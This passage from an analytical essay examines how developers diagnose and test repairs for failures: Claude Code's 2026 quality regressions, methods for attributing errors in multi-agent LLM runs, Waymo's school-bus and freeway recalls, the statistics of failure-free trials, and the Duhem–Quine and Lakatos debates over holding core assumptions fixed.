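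Someone who resumed an old session on 27 March at the default effort would have had both problems, while a colleague who had chosen high effort and never took a break would have had neither. Together, users' complaints looked like a broad, uneven decline over several weeks, although none of the three changes lasted the whole time.

Two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder to find. One, on message queues, ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers didn't see it even when they tested the version that customers used. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm it.

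Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raises on sound code.

The prompt line told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write even less between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time to test the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out.

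Anthropic does not say how many lines and evaluations it tried. As with OpenAI's search for the reward behind the goblins, a wide enough search will turn up something by chance, though the same drop in two models makes chance less likely. Anthropic also says that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so it might have been harmless in the old prompt.

### Comparing routes and undoing changes

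In both episodes, customers could reach the same models by more than one route. If the trained parameters had been at fault, answers should have got worse on every route that used them. In 2025, misrouting on Amazon's Bedrock service peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two bugs affected neither service. In 2026, the faults were in Claude Code and related products, and customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

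The comparison is most informative when engineers send identical requests down both routes, because customers on different services may ask for different things. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, they need about 370 independent requests. For a fault that affects 0.0004%, they need about 750,000. With sticky routing, 370 messages in one conversation would count as little more than one independent request. Even if one route works, the parts it shares with the faulty route may still contain a bug, since a bug like the compiler's may appear only at a particular batch size.

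Reproducing a failure requires restoring the conditions in which it happened, including any that nobody thought to save. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated system at 24 points and restarted it from each. Its tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one test and 20% in another. Restored copies always agreed with one another but diverged from the original run at 9 of the 24 points in the first test and 20 in the second, because the saved files left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. Comparing the copies only with one another, or checking only whether the task succeeded, would have missed the problem.

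Undoing one change at a time can mislead engineers when faults overlap. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, but the reasoning bug lasted until 10 April. Anyone who looked at complaints on 8 April might have concluded that the effort setting had never mattered. Engineers can avoid this by testing each change on tasks that the other faults don't affect, such as short sessions with no break.

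### Whether developers blame the software too readily

Developers have reasons to prefer a software fault to a worse model as the explanation for a failure, since they can fix a bug in days and customers may forgive it more easily. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports that some users suspected Anthropic of cutting quality to save money. Anthropic replied that the models themselves "didn't regress".

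The 2025 report gives stronger evidence for its diagnosis than the 2026 report does. It shows the code of the old workaround, names the faulty operation, gives error rates for each platform and describes a test program that Anthropic shared with the compiler's engineers. The 2026 report gives dates, the wording of the prompt line and the 3% result, but it doesn't name the evaluation or explain how Anthropic confirmed that its API was unaffected. Neither report gives complaint rates before and after the fixes. Outsiders can't inspect the routing logs, the trained parameters or the internal test results.

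Anthropic admits in the 2026 report that it deliberately lowered the default effort, which reduced the amount of thinking behind each answer. It says it wanted to shorten delays and make users' allowances last longer, and calls the decision the wrong trade-off. Whatever the motive, users who suspected a deliberate reduction were partly right.

Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that Claude had reasoned less deeply since the start of 2026, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*. The earliest of Anthropic's three changes came on 4 March, so none of them can explain a decline in January or February. The decline may not have been real, because Anthropic had made Claude's reasoning less visible, which could have lowered any measure based on displayed reasoning. Users also cited falling benchmark scores,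 but the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tests and differed little where the tests overlapped.

Outsiders can check more when a developer publishes part of the code, as OpenAI does for its programming tool Codex, although they still can't trace faults on its servers in the same way. After complaints about Codex, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large fault, only shifts in behaviour and several smaller problems. But John Zachary Fitch, an outside developer, traced a remaining fault to a security change from 30 September 2025. Programs that Codex started could lose the settings that told them where to find shared code, and some then ran far more slowly. Fitch published the cause, a way to reproduce it and speed measurements on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day.

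### Which agent and which step

When several agents work on a task, developers also want to know which one went wrong and when. In 2025, researchers released Who&When, a dataset of logs from 184 failed runs. In 126 runs, software assembled the team of agents automatically. The other 58 used a hand-designed system in which an orchestrator plans the work and directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. For each run, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

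Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DoVer* that the leading language models of the time correctly identified that step in fewer than 10% of runs. Part of the difficulty came from the instructions. Numbering the steps in the log and adding a short version of the annotators' guidance raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24% on the hand-designed system.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model first work out which earlier results each step used, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, a web agent retrieved a correct table of films, a second agent left one film out of a comparison, and the final answer was five instead of six. DeFA correctly identified the comparison as the source of the error, four steps after the table appeared and three before the wrong answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution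 in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with simple prompts.

| Method | Runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt, GLM-5.2 (Deng and colleagues) | All 184 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 (Deng and colleagues) | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | Sample of automatic teams | 66.7% | 50.8% |
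| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | Sample of hand-designed system | 82.1% | 35.7% |

*CatchBench* (2026) likewise found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 missed the decisive step in about half of the runs it used. For a developer who only needs to know where to start reading, the simple methods are nearly as good as DeFA. With GLM-5.2, the single prompt came within three steps of the marked error in 68.5% of runs, compared with 71.7% for DeFA.

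Methods for finding the faulty step are much more accurate on errors that researchers plant than on natural ones. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to pick out the faulty step from its words and strings of characters. It was right for 90.9% of the planted errors but only 27.1% of the natural ones in another dataset. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap, with 91.4% on planted errors and 27% to 45% on four sets of natural ones. Planted errors may have recognisable wording, and they interrupt a run that was otherwise going well. A developer should expect accuracy closer to the lower figures.

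Incomplete logs explain some of the difficulty. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably attributed without that information. On 220 newly recorded failures, adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised accuracy in identifying the exact step at fault from 17% to 30%. Letting the program rerun parts of the system raised accuracy to 33%.

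It can also be unclear which step caused a failure. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and doubted the marked step in 14. Some runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own error. In others, the orchestrator gave an impossible instruction and the web agent then clicked on something irrelevant, so both were at fault. GPT-5's answer matched the marked step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that a diagnosis list several possible steps, with reasons for each.

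Which agent is at fault also depends on the definition used. Suppose one agent invents a figure at step 3 and another, whose job is to check figures, approves it at step 5. Under Who&When's definition, the first agent is at fault because correcting step 3 would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker because the run could still have recovered until step 5. Developers might reasonably repair either agent or both.

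A dataset that labels which agent failed can also hide a fault in the software. Wang and colleagues searched the Who&When logs and found that 26 of the 58 runs of the hand-designed system ended when a content filter at the model's provider stopped the orchestrator. The harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Yet in 21 of 25 such runs, the label names an agent other than the orchestrator as the one that failed. The label may still be right if that agent had already ruined the run, but an analyst who read only the labels would not learn that the filter had stopped it.

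Wang and colleagues also had a language model read 95 failed runs in full. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. If these readings are right, a separate program that checks the agents' conclusions against the log during the run could prevent many failures. The readings have the same weakness as the labels, though, because nobody reran the systems to see whether correcting the suspected error would have changed the result.

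Ma and colleagues did rerun their systems. They edited an instruction or plan at the suspected step, kept everything before it and let the agents continue. On tasks for the hand-designed system, this turned 18% to 28% of failures into successes and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the suspected causes. In some runs, any of several edits repaired the failure, so a successful repair did not always identify a unique cause.

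## Testing a diagnosis by repairing the suspected fault

Developers can test almost any diagnosis by changing only the suspected assumption and checking whether the failure goes away. For example, they can restart an agent's failed run with one instruction corrected. The test takes little extra work because they have to attempt a repair anyway, but its result is easy to misread.

### What each result shows

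Let D be the diagnosis that a particular fault caused the failures. The prediction that a repair will stop them also assumes that the repair removes the fault from every system in use (R) and that no other fault produces the same failure (S):

(D ∧ R ∧ S) → the failures stop.

If the failures continue, at least one of D, R and S is false: the diagnosis is wrong, the developers carried out the repair badly, or the diagnosis is incomplete. This is Duhem's problem again, because the failures alone don't show which assumption is false, but there are now fewer assumptions to check. Developers can often check R directly by looking up which software each failed system was running.

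If the failures stop, the diagnosis has gained support, but several other explanations remain:

| Why the failures might stop | How to check |
|---|---|
| The repair removed the cause | Put the fault back in a simulator and see whether the failures return |
| The repair hides the symptom | Look for the fault at a stage before the repair acts |
| Another change in the same release did it | Test each change separately |
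| Conditions changed | Run the old version on the new cases |
| Chance | Collect more trials |

For example, OpenAI's instruction to its coding tool not to mention goblins hid a symptom, as did the workaround that concealed the compiler bug in Claude's software.

### How many failure-free trials are enough

Suppose a system failed in a share p of independent trials before the repair. If the repair did nothing, the chance that the next n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once n reaches about 3 ÷ p.

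| Earlier failure rate | Clean trials needed to rule out an unchanged rate | Clean trials needed to rule out a fall to one-tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

The number of trials in the middle column is enough to claim that the failure rate has fallen. A developer who wants to call the problem fixed needs at least the number in the last column, because a repair that removed only nine-tenths of the failures would often pass the shorter test. No number of trials can show that the rate is zero. A single failure during testing increases the number of trials needed. If the earlier rate was 1 in 100, ruling out an unchanged rate takes about 470 trials when one of them fails.

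These figures treat p as known. If developers see three failures in 300 trials, repair the system and then see none in 300 more, the evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because three failures scattered at random over 600 trials would all land in the first 300 about one time in eight. Developers also tend to start a repair after an unusually bad spell, when the failure rate would often have dropped anyway.

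### Waymo's school-bus violations

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has spent more than a year trying to stop its cars from passing school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a bus that is showing its stop signals, which are flashing red lights and a stop arm (a sign that swings out from the side of the bus).

The first widely reported violation happened in Atlanta in September 2025, when a Waymo car came out of a side street and drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus had partly blocked the driveway and the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign. Waymo said it had updated its software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October.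 NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to the agency's *Investigation* PE25013.

The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, no bus driver had reported a problem, but the district found 19 violations by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week since the school year began.

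By then, Waymo's engineers had reached a different diagnosis. The company set it out in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. This rule had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off. Waymo changed the software so that a car no longer puts clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for a bus with active signals.

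The timing supports this diagnosis, since Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, soon after the release spread. But the remedy was a poor test of the diagnosis because the same update contained "other enhancements" to how the cars behave around school buses. Even complete success would not have shown that the priority rule caused the failures. The remedy, as Waymo describes it, also does not change the new prediction method. If that method still wrongly identifies a car as blocking someone, the error could show up in other situations.

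Austin ISD's lawyers soon concluded that the repair had failed. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), they told Waymo that five of the 19 violations came after the company's 5 November letter, which had assured the district that updates were in place. But Waymo didn't finish installing the software until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars without it. A violation by such a car would count against R, the assumption that the repair had reached every car, but not against the diagnosis.

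Later violations are harder to explain away. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, an increase of five in about five school weeks. The old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced 7.5 on average, and five or fewer about 24% of the time, so this is weak evidence of improvement in Austin. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers. All drivers together pass Austin's buses illegally a little over 7,000 times a year, but a fair comparison needs the number of times Waymo's cars and human drivers each met a stopped bus.

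In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot. Two Waymo cars spent four hours there, and two or three more violations followed. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo described its work with the district as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo would have had little need for such data if its engineers thought the priority rule explained everything, so it probably also suspected that its cars misread some buses' lights. A session like this is useful for collecting examples but too short to test a repair. If cars fail at one bus in 100, there is still a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 100 staged encounters.

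The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes yet another kind of failure in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

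A perfect repair of the priority rule would probably not have prevented this, because nothing required the car to stay once it was treating the signals as off. It is also too early to call the assistant's answer the cause, because the NTSB's account is preliminary and the board has not determined a probable cause. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) nevertheless presents the incident as evidence that human support errors lead to dangerous outcomes. It also reports that the assistant confirmed no children were present, although the question was about the bus's signals.

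### The regulator's check on the remedy

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a recall's remedy works. The agency noted that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the software. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will also use it to look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

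Most of the violations NHTSA counted came after the remedy, which shows that the remedy did not end them, but not how far their rate fell. Suppose schools recorded 20 violations in the 12 weeks of term before the remedy and 25 in the 30 weeks after it. Most would have come after the remedy, even though the weekly rate had halved. More cars on the road, or more schools checking their video, could also raise the later count. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the regulator marked the total as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates.

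Waymo's reply is stronger evidence than it may sound. Schools were in session for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, so at 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone should have recorded about 30. Even at a tenth of that rate, the chance of the district recording none would have been only about 5%. If the district kept reviewing its video and the police kept issuing citations as before, violations there have almost certainly fallen by around 90% or more.

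But citations are only a proxy for violations. The event of 22 September 2025, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, led to no citation. Austin found its violations only because it had cameras and reviewed the footage. Education Week (2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district had no documented incidents, which could reflect better driving there or fewer people checking. If the violations did stop in March, they stopped four months after the November remedy, so some later change may have stopped them. Waymo's reply can therefore be true even if the diagnosis behind the recall is incomplete.

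### One fault or several

The explanations from Waymo and others could all be true. A car may have a bad rule, poor recognition of lights and an assistant who sometimes makes mistakes, and repairing the rule would then expose the other two faults. Waymo's filing gives this view some support. The company's engineers found the problem with the priority rule while looking into "increased rates" of passing buses, which suggests that cars had sometimes passed buses before the August release. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the rule, the last on 14 November.

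Several faults seem more likely than one, and the January incident is the best evidence for that. A single weakness could still explain much of this if the cars often fail to recognise active signals, which would account for why the Atlanta car drove on and why the January car had to ask the assistant. It might even explain some events that Waymo attributed to the priority rule, since a car that classifies a school bus as an ordinary bus should get out of its way. But it can't explain the assistant's wrong answer or why the rate rose after a change to prediction.

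Recordings from the cars could settle the matter, because each fault would leave a different trace:

| Suspected fault | What the recording would show | Change to test by replaying the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Priority rule | The car registers active signals, then moves to clear the way | Use the new rule |
| Recognition of signals | The signals are visible, but the car registers them as off or uncertain | Tell the car that they are on |
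| Blocked view | The signals are out of sight of every sensor until the car has moved | Move the obstacle |
| Remote assistant | The car waits, gets a wrong answer and moves | Change the answer to "Yes" |

Replaying the incidents could also separate the effects of the two parts of the November update. Engineers would run each recorded encounter four times, with the old software, with only the new rule, with only the other enhancements, and with both. Suppose the old software passes the bus in 40 recordings. If the new rule alone prevents 30 of these violations and the enhancements alone prevent 4, the missing rule was the main fault. If each prevents only 4 but together they prevent 30, most of the violations had two causes, and neither repair would have looked worthwhile when tested alone.

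In a replay, the other drivers can't respond when the simulated car behaves differently from the recorded one. This matters little for the first second or two, when the car decides whether to move, but more for what happens afterwards.

### Recalling cars before a remedy exists

Waymo, by contrast, filed a recall for its freeway problem while it was still working on a remedy. Reuters reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the company filed the recall on 19 November 2026 because its cars might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. California had just barred the cars from freeways, and Waymo had stopped using freeways throughout the country. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

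In the school-bus recall, Waymo announced a fault and a completed repair together. In the freeway recall, it admitted the failure and removed the danger by keeping its cars off freeways, without having to commit to a cause. The pause also postpones any test of a diagnosis by repair. Cars that stay off freeways will not enter closed freeway lanes, whatever made them do so before, so a clean record during the pause is not evidence for any diagnosis. The same would have been true in Austin if Waymo had agreed to the district's request to keep its cars off the road during school travel hours.

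NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar but smaller pause. A Waymo car detected deep water on a 40 mph road and slowed but did not stop. The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, and called this an interim remedy while it developed a final one.

Waymo had already tried one repair for freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), first filed in June, lists 13 occasions when cars drove into construction zones. Six were in Phoenix in April, after which Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo concluded that the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The remedy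 in NHTSA's amended version of the report, from July, covers both possibilities and also makes cars slow down when they may be in a construction zone.

Repairing every suspected fault at once is sensible when lives are at risk, but it prevents engineers from learning which one mattered. Waymo's June repair addressed both the cars' priorities and their recognition of closures, so when the company had to file another freeway recall in November, engineers could not tell from that repair which of the two to look at first.

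The 13 events also show how easily someone could overestimate the evidence that a repair worked. They happened on only three days (one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May) because several cars made the same mistake at around the same time. Treating them as 13 independent failures in 37 days would suggest that nine days without a failure are enough to rule out an unchanged failure rate. Counting each of the three days as one failure raises that to 37 days. Only days of freeway driving should count, both before and after the repair. If restrictions kept the cars off freeways for part of the spring, the same failures happened over fewer days of driving, so the rate was higher and fewer than 37 days without a failure would be enough. Counting the construction closures the cars encounter would be better than counting days, because a day without a closure doesn't test the repair.

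### Who should run the test

Only Waymo can run the most informative version of the test, which is to change one part of its software and replay the same encounter. Waymo also decides which incidents count as related to a fault, which changes to release together and when to stop investigating. In its school-bus filing, it mentions a "successful validation" before the update's release but doesn't give the number of encounters or the failure rate. By the arithmetic above, a validation of 100 encounters and one of 30,000 would support very different claims.

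A school district can't replay incidents, but it can see whether violations continue. Austin's district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. On 20 November 2025, three days after Waymo finished installing its software updates, the district told the company that they were not working. The district could not explain the failure because its cameras do not show what the car had recognised, whether it had asked for help or which software it was running.

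NHTSA can demand the missing records. A week before the recall, it asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, a number that would turn the count of violations into a rate. For each incident, it asked for the software version, the time of any request for remote help and video of the remote assistant's involvement. It also asked for renderings of the car's planned path and the movements it had predicted for others. Waymo had to list every relevant change to the system since March 2020 and hand over its test results, including drafts. Failing to respond fully can cost a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

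With those records, the regulator can count incidents that Waymo classed as unrelated and check whether a car that failed had the new software. It still relies on the company for the recordings and for an explanation of why the car moved. It is also slow, and opened its query almost a year after the remedy was in place. In a stronger test, the regulator would choose the recorded encounters, withhold some until Waymo had finished its repair, and decide in advance what counts as a failure and how many trials without a failure are enough. Waymo would then run the old and new software on all the encounters, testing one change at a time.

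## The argument that a fixed core assumption blocks correction

A test by repair changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed. Developers may also keep an assumption fixed for years because the project depends on it. Suppose a team never questions its core assumption that patients' records contain an early sign of sepsis. If the records contain no such sign, the team can respond to each failure by relabelling cases, retraining the model or moving the alert threshold, and never discover that the assumption is false. This suggests a general argument that declaring a core assumption fixed prevents correction.

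Whether the argument works depends partly on what "fixed" means. An assumption is held fixed when it is not open to revision, but this can happen in four ways:

| How the assumption is fixed | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| For one test | Engineers trust the labels while they test the live software | The test finishes |
| By research policy | A team agrees to look for faults elsewhere before it questions the records | The team changes its policy |
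| With probability one | A program that weighs possible faults gives the core assumption a probability of 1 | Someone rewrites the program |
| By a lock | A contract or software design stops a hospital from changing the model's inputs | Whoever controls the contract or design agrees to a change |

An assumption can be fixed in one of these ways but not the others. A researcher might think the core assumption is only 60% likely to be true and still follow a policy of not questioning it this year. A hospital might be certain that an assumption is false but have no right to change it.

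The argument has three premises:

1. Developers can explain any failure by changing auxiliary assumptions.
2. If the core assumption is fixed, they change only auxiliary assumptions.
3. If the core assumption is false, changing auxiliary assumptions cannot remove the error.

If all three premises are true, holding a false core assumption fixed blocks correction. The first and third premises are compatible because explaining a failure is easier than preventing the next one. For example, after a bad month, a team can say that the labels were late, relabel everything, and then have an equally bad month. The second and third premises are enough to show that the error remains, and the first adds that no failure will ever force the developers to admit it.

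### Whether auxiliary assumptions can explain any failure

The first premise comes from Quine's claim that a person can keep any belief by changing enough others. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he wrote that a person could do this by dismissing an observation as a hallucination, or even by amending the laws of logic, but he added that no statement is immune to revision. His view therefore allows developers to either keep or give up a core assumption after any failure.

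Grünbaum (1959), in *The Duhemian Argument*, objected that logic does not guarantee a suitable replacement for the auxiliary assumptions. Let T be the core assumption and A the auxiliaries. Together they imply that the model will succeed, and it fails. To keep T and explain the failure, the developers need a different set of auxiliaries, A′, such that

(T ∧ A′) → the model fails.

Grünbaum argued that someone has to show in each case that a non-trivial A′ exists. If none exists, the developers cannot both keep T and account for what happened.

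The word "non-trivial" matters because people can always keep a sentence true by changing what its words mean. In *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, Verhaegh recounts Grünbaum's example of someone who claims that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic. After seeing others drink it safely, that person could keep the sentence true by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic. Developers would do much the same if they responded to missed patients by redefining sepsis as whatever their model detects.

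Quine largely conceded the point. In a 1962 letter to Grünbaum, he called the thesis, as he had used it, "probably trivial" and said he had not put it forward as interesting in itself. Verhaegh argues that Quine was making only a point about logic, which leaves open which belief to revise. Other considerations, such as simplicity and disturbing as few beliefs as possible, can still make one revision reasonable and another absurd.

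The sepsis team's core assumption is unusually easy to defend when predictions fail, because the team assumes only that the records contain some early sign. If one model can't find it, a better one might, so the team can keep blaming its models without redefining any terms. The team can make the assumption easier to test by specifying how strong the sign should be.

For example, suppose each patient's record held a single yes-or-no entry, and 60 of 1,000 patients with a "yes" developed sepsis, compared with 40 of 1,000 with a "no". The best any model could do is rank every "yes" above every "no", which gives an AUROC of about 0.55. A team that had assumed these records could support an AUROC of 0.80 could not blame the model, and could blame the labels only until someone checked them. Real records have thousands of entries, and almost no two patients have identical ones, so the best possible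 score is much harder to calculate. The first premise is therefore close to true when the core assumption is vague, but false when it is precise and the auxiliary assumptions have passed independent checks.

### Protecting the core by policy

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were often right to protect a core assumption. In his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he describes science as a competition between research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members agree not to blame for failed predictions. They instead revise the auxiliary assumptions that form a protective belt around the core. In Newton's programme, the hard core was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation.

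Lakatos illustrated the policy in a 1968 essay with an imaginary Newtonian who never blames the law of gravitation when a planet strays slightly from its predicted orbit. The Newtonian suggests that an unknown small planet is pulling on it, calculates where that planet should be, and builds a bigger telescope to look for it. When the telescope finds nothing, the Newtonian proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the small planet, and sends a satellite to detect the cloud. If the satellite finds nothing either, the Newtonian can question the theory behind the satellite's instruments.

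Each repair in the story predicts something new that an instrument could detect, even though the repairs could look like a way to avoid ever being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that Lakatos called a programme progressive if each new version makes new predictions and some of them come true. A programme degenerates if its repairs predict nothing new or if their new predictions keep failing. Under a later amendment, a known fact can also count as a new prediction, provided nobody designed the core to explain it.

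A sepsis team can apply the same standard. Suppose it explains a shortfall by saying that night staff enter their notes in the morning, which makes the labels late. The shortfall should then be concentrated among patients who fall ill at night, and should shrink when the team uses the automatic time stamps on blood samples. If both predictions come true, the team has learned something and has some reason to keep its core assumption. If the team says only that the new hospital is "different", it has explained the failure without predicting anything.

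Lakatos accepted that scientists might have to abandon the hard core once a programme stops predicting new facts. The second premise is therefore true only while the policy lasts, and in his version, a long run of unproductive repairs is a reason to end the policy.

Paul Feyerabend, who also contributed to Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, pointed out that Lakatos set no limit on how long scientists may wait for a degenerating programme to recover, and that his standards have no practical force without one. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover, so any particular limit is open to the question "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos answered that his job was to appraise programmes and not to advise scientists, who may persist with a degenerating programme if they are honest about its record. Feyerabend replied that having a standard which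 never guides anyone's decisions is hardly different from having none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as still open, and gives the example of a programme in research on IQ that a follower of Lakatos classed as degenerating 13 years before new evidence put it ahead of its rival.

Suppose that when the core assumption is true, each repair has an independent 40% chance of working. A team that drops the assumption after three failed repairs will abandon a true one 22% of the time (0.6³). If the team waits for five failures, that falls to 8%, but when the assumption is false, patients go through two more useless repairs.

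Logic doesn't determine how many failed repairs to allow, but Feyerabend's objection is less serious for a deployed system than for a science. A hospital can stop using a model after three failed repairs without deciding that its core assumption is false, and researchers elsewhere can keep investigating that assumption. The hospital needs a deadline for ending the risk to patients, which it can set before the first repair.

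### When a false core assumption does no harm

Contrary to the third premise, predictions based on a false core assumption need not stay wrong. Engineers still rely on Newton's laws for most purposes, although the laws get Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) say that every model now in use in social science is false and that an analyst with enough data could reject any of them. Gelman and Shalizi still consider fitting such models essential to understanding the data.

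Changing an auxiliary assumption can sometimes remove the error completely. Suppose a team predicts sepsis from heart rate alone and assumes that the risk rises in a straight line, when it actually rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The model's probabilities are wrong, but it still ranks every patient correctly because a higher heart rate always means a higher risk. The team can add a table that converts each score into the share of patients with that score who developed sepsis. The straight-line assumption is still false, but the probabilities are now right. They may be wrong again for a patient whose heart rate is higher than any in the table's data, because the team then has only the straight line to rely on.

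If the records contained no early sign of sepsis, no such table could help, and neither could better labels, a new threshold or a larger model. The hospital would have to collect something new, such as continuous temperature readings, and so give up the assumption that its existing records were enough. The third premise therefore holds when the false core assumption is about what information the model has, but it can fail when that assumption is about the form of the relation between inputs and outcomes.

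### What a second failure does to the probabilities

In the earlier sepsis calculation, one failure lowered the probability of T, the assumption that records hold an early sign, from 0.90 to 0.79, and left the assumption about the labels at 0.15. Suppose the developers discard the old labels and have doctors relabel all the cases from the charts. A check on a sample of the new labels puts the probability that they are right at 0.95. Nobody compares them with the old ones, so T stays at 0.79. The developers retrain and retest the model, and it fails again.

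The chance of a failure is as before, 0.01 if both assumptions are true and 0.5 otherwise. (The table uses 0.788 for T, to limit rounding errors.)

| Combination | Before the second failure | Chance of failure | Product | After the second failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, new labels right | 0.749 | 0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.056 |
| T true, new labels wrong | 0.039 | 0.5 | 0.0197 | 0.148 |
| T false, new labels right | 0.201 | 0.5 | 0.1007 | 0.756 |
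| T false, new labels wrong | 0.011 | 0.5 | 0.0053 | 0.040 |

T falls to about 0.20, while the assumption that the new labels are right falls only to about 0.81. The labels were the obvious thing to doubt after the first failure, but they have since passed a check, so the obvious thing to doubt now is the core assumption.

If the developers had fixed T at 1, only the top two rows would be possible, with starting probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The products would be 0.0095 and 0.025, so the probability that the new labels are right would fall to 0.0095 ÷ 0.0345, or about 0.28. The developers would conclude that the doctors had probably got the labels wrong, although a check had just found the opposite. They might pay for a third set of labels, and after another failure they would reject those too.

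These figures depend on the guesses behind them. If the developers had compared the two sets of labels and confirmed that the old ones were wrong, T would have started at 0.90 and fallen to 0.38. If a shortfall were 95% likely whenever the records held no early sign, T would have started at 0.66 and fallen to 0.07. In all these versions the core assumption becomes less likely than not, a change that can't appear if its probability is fixed at 1.

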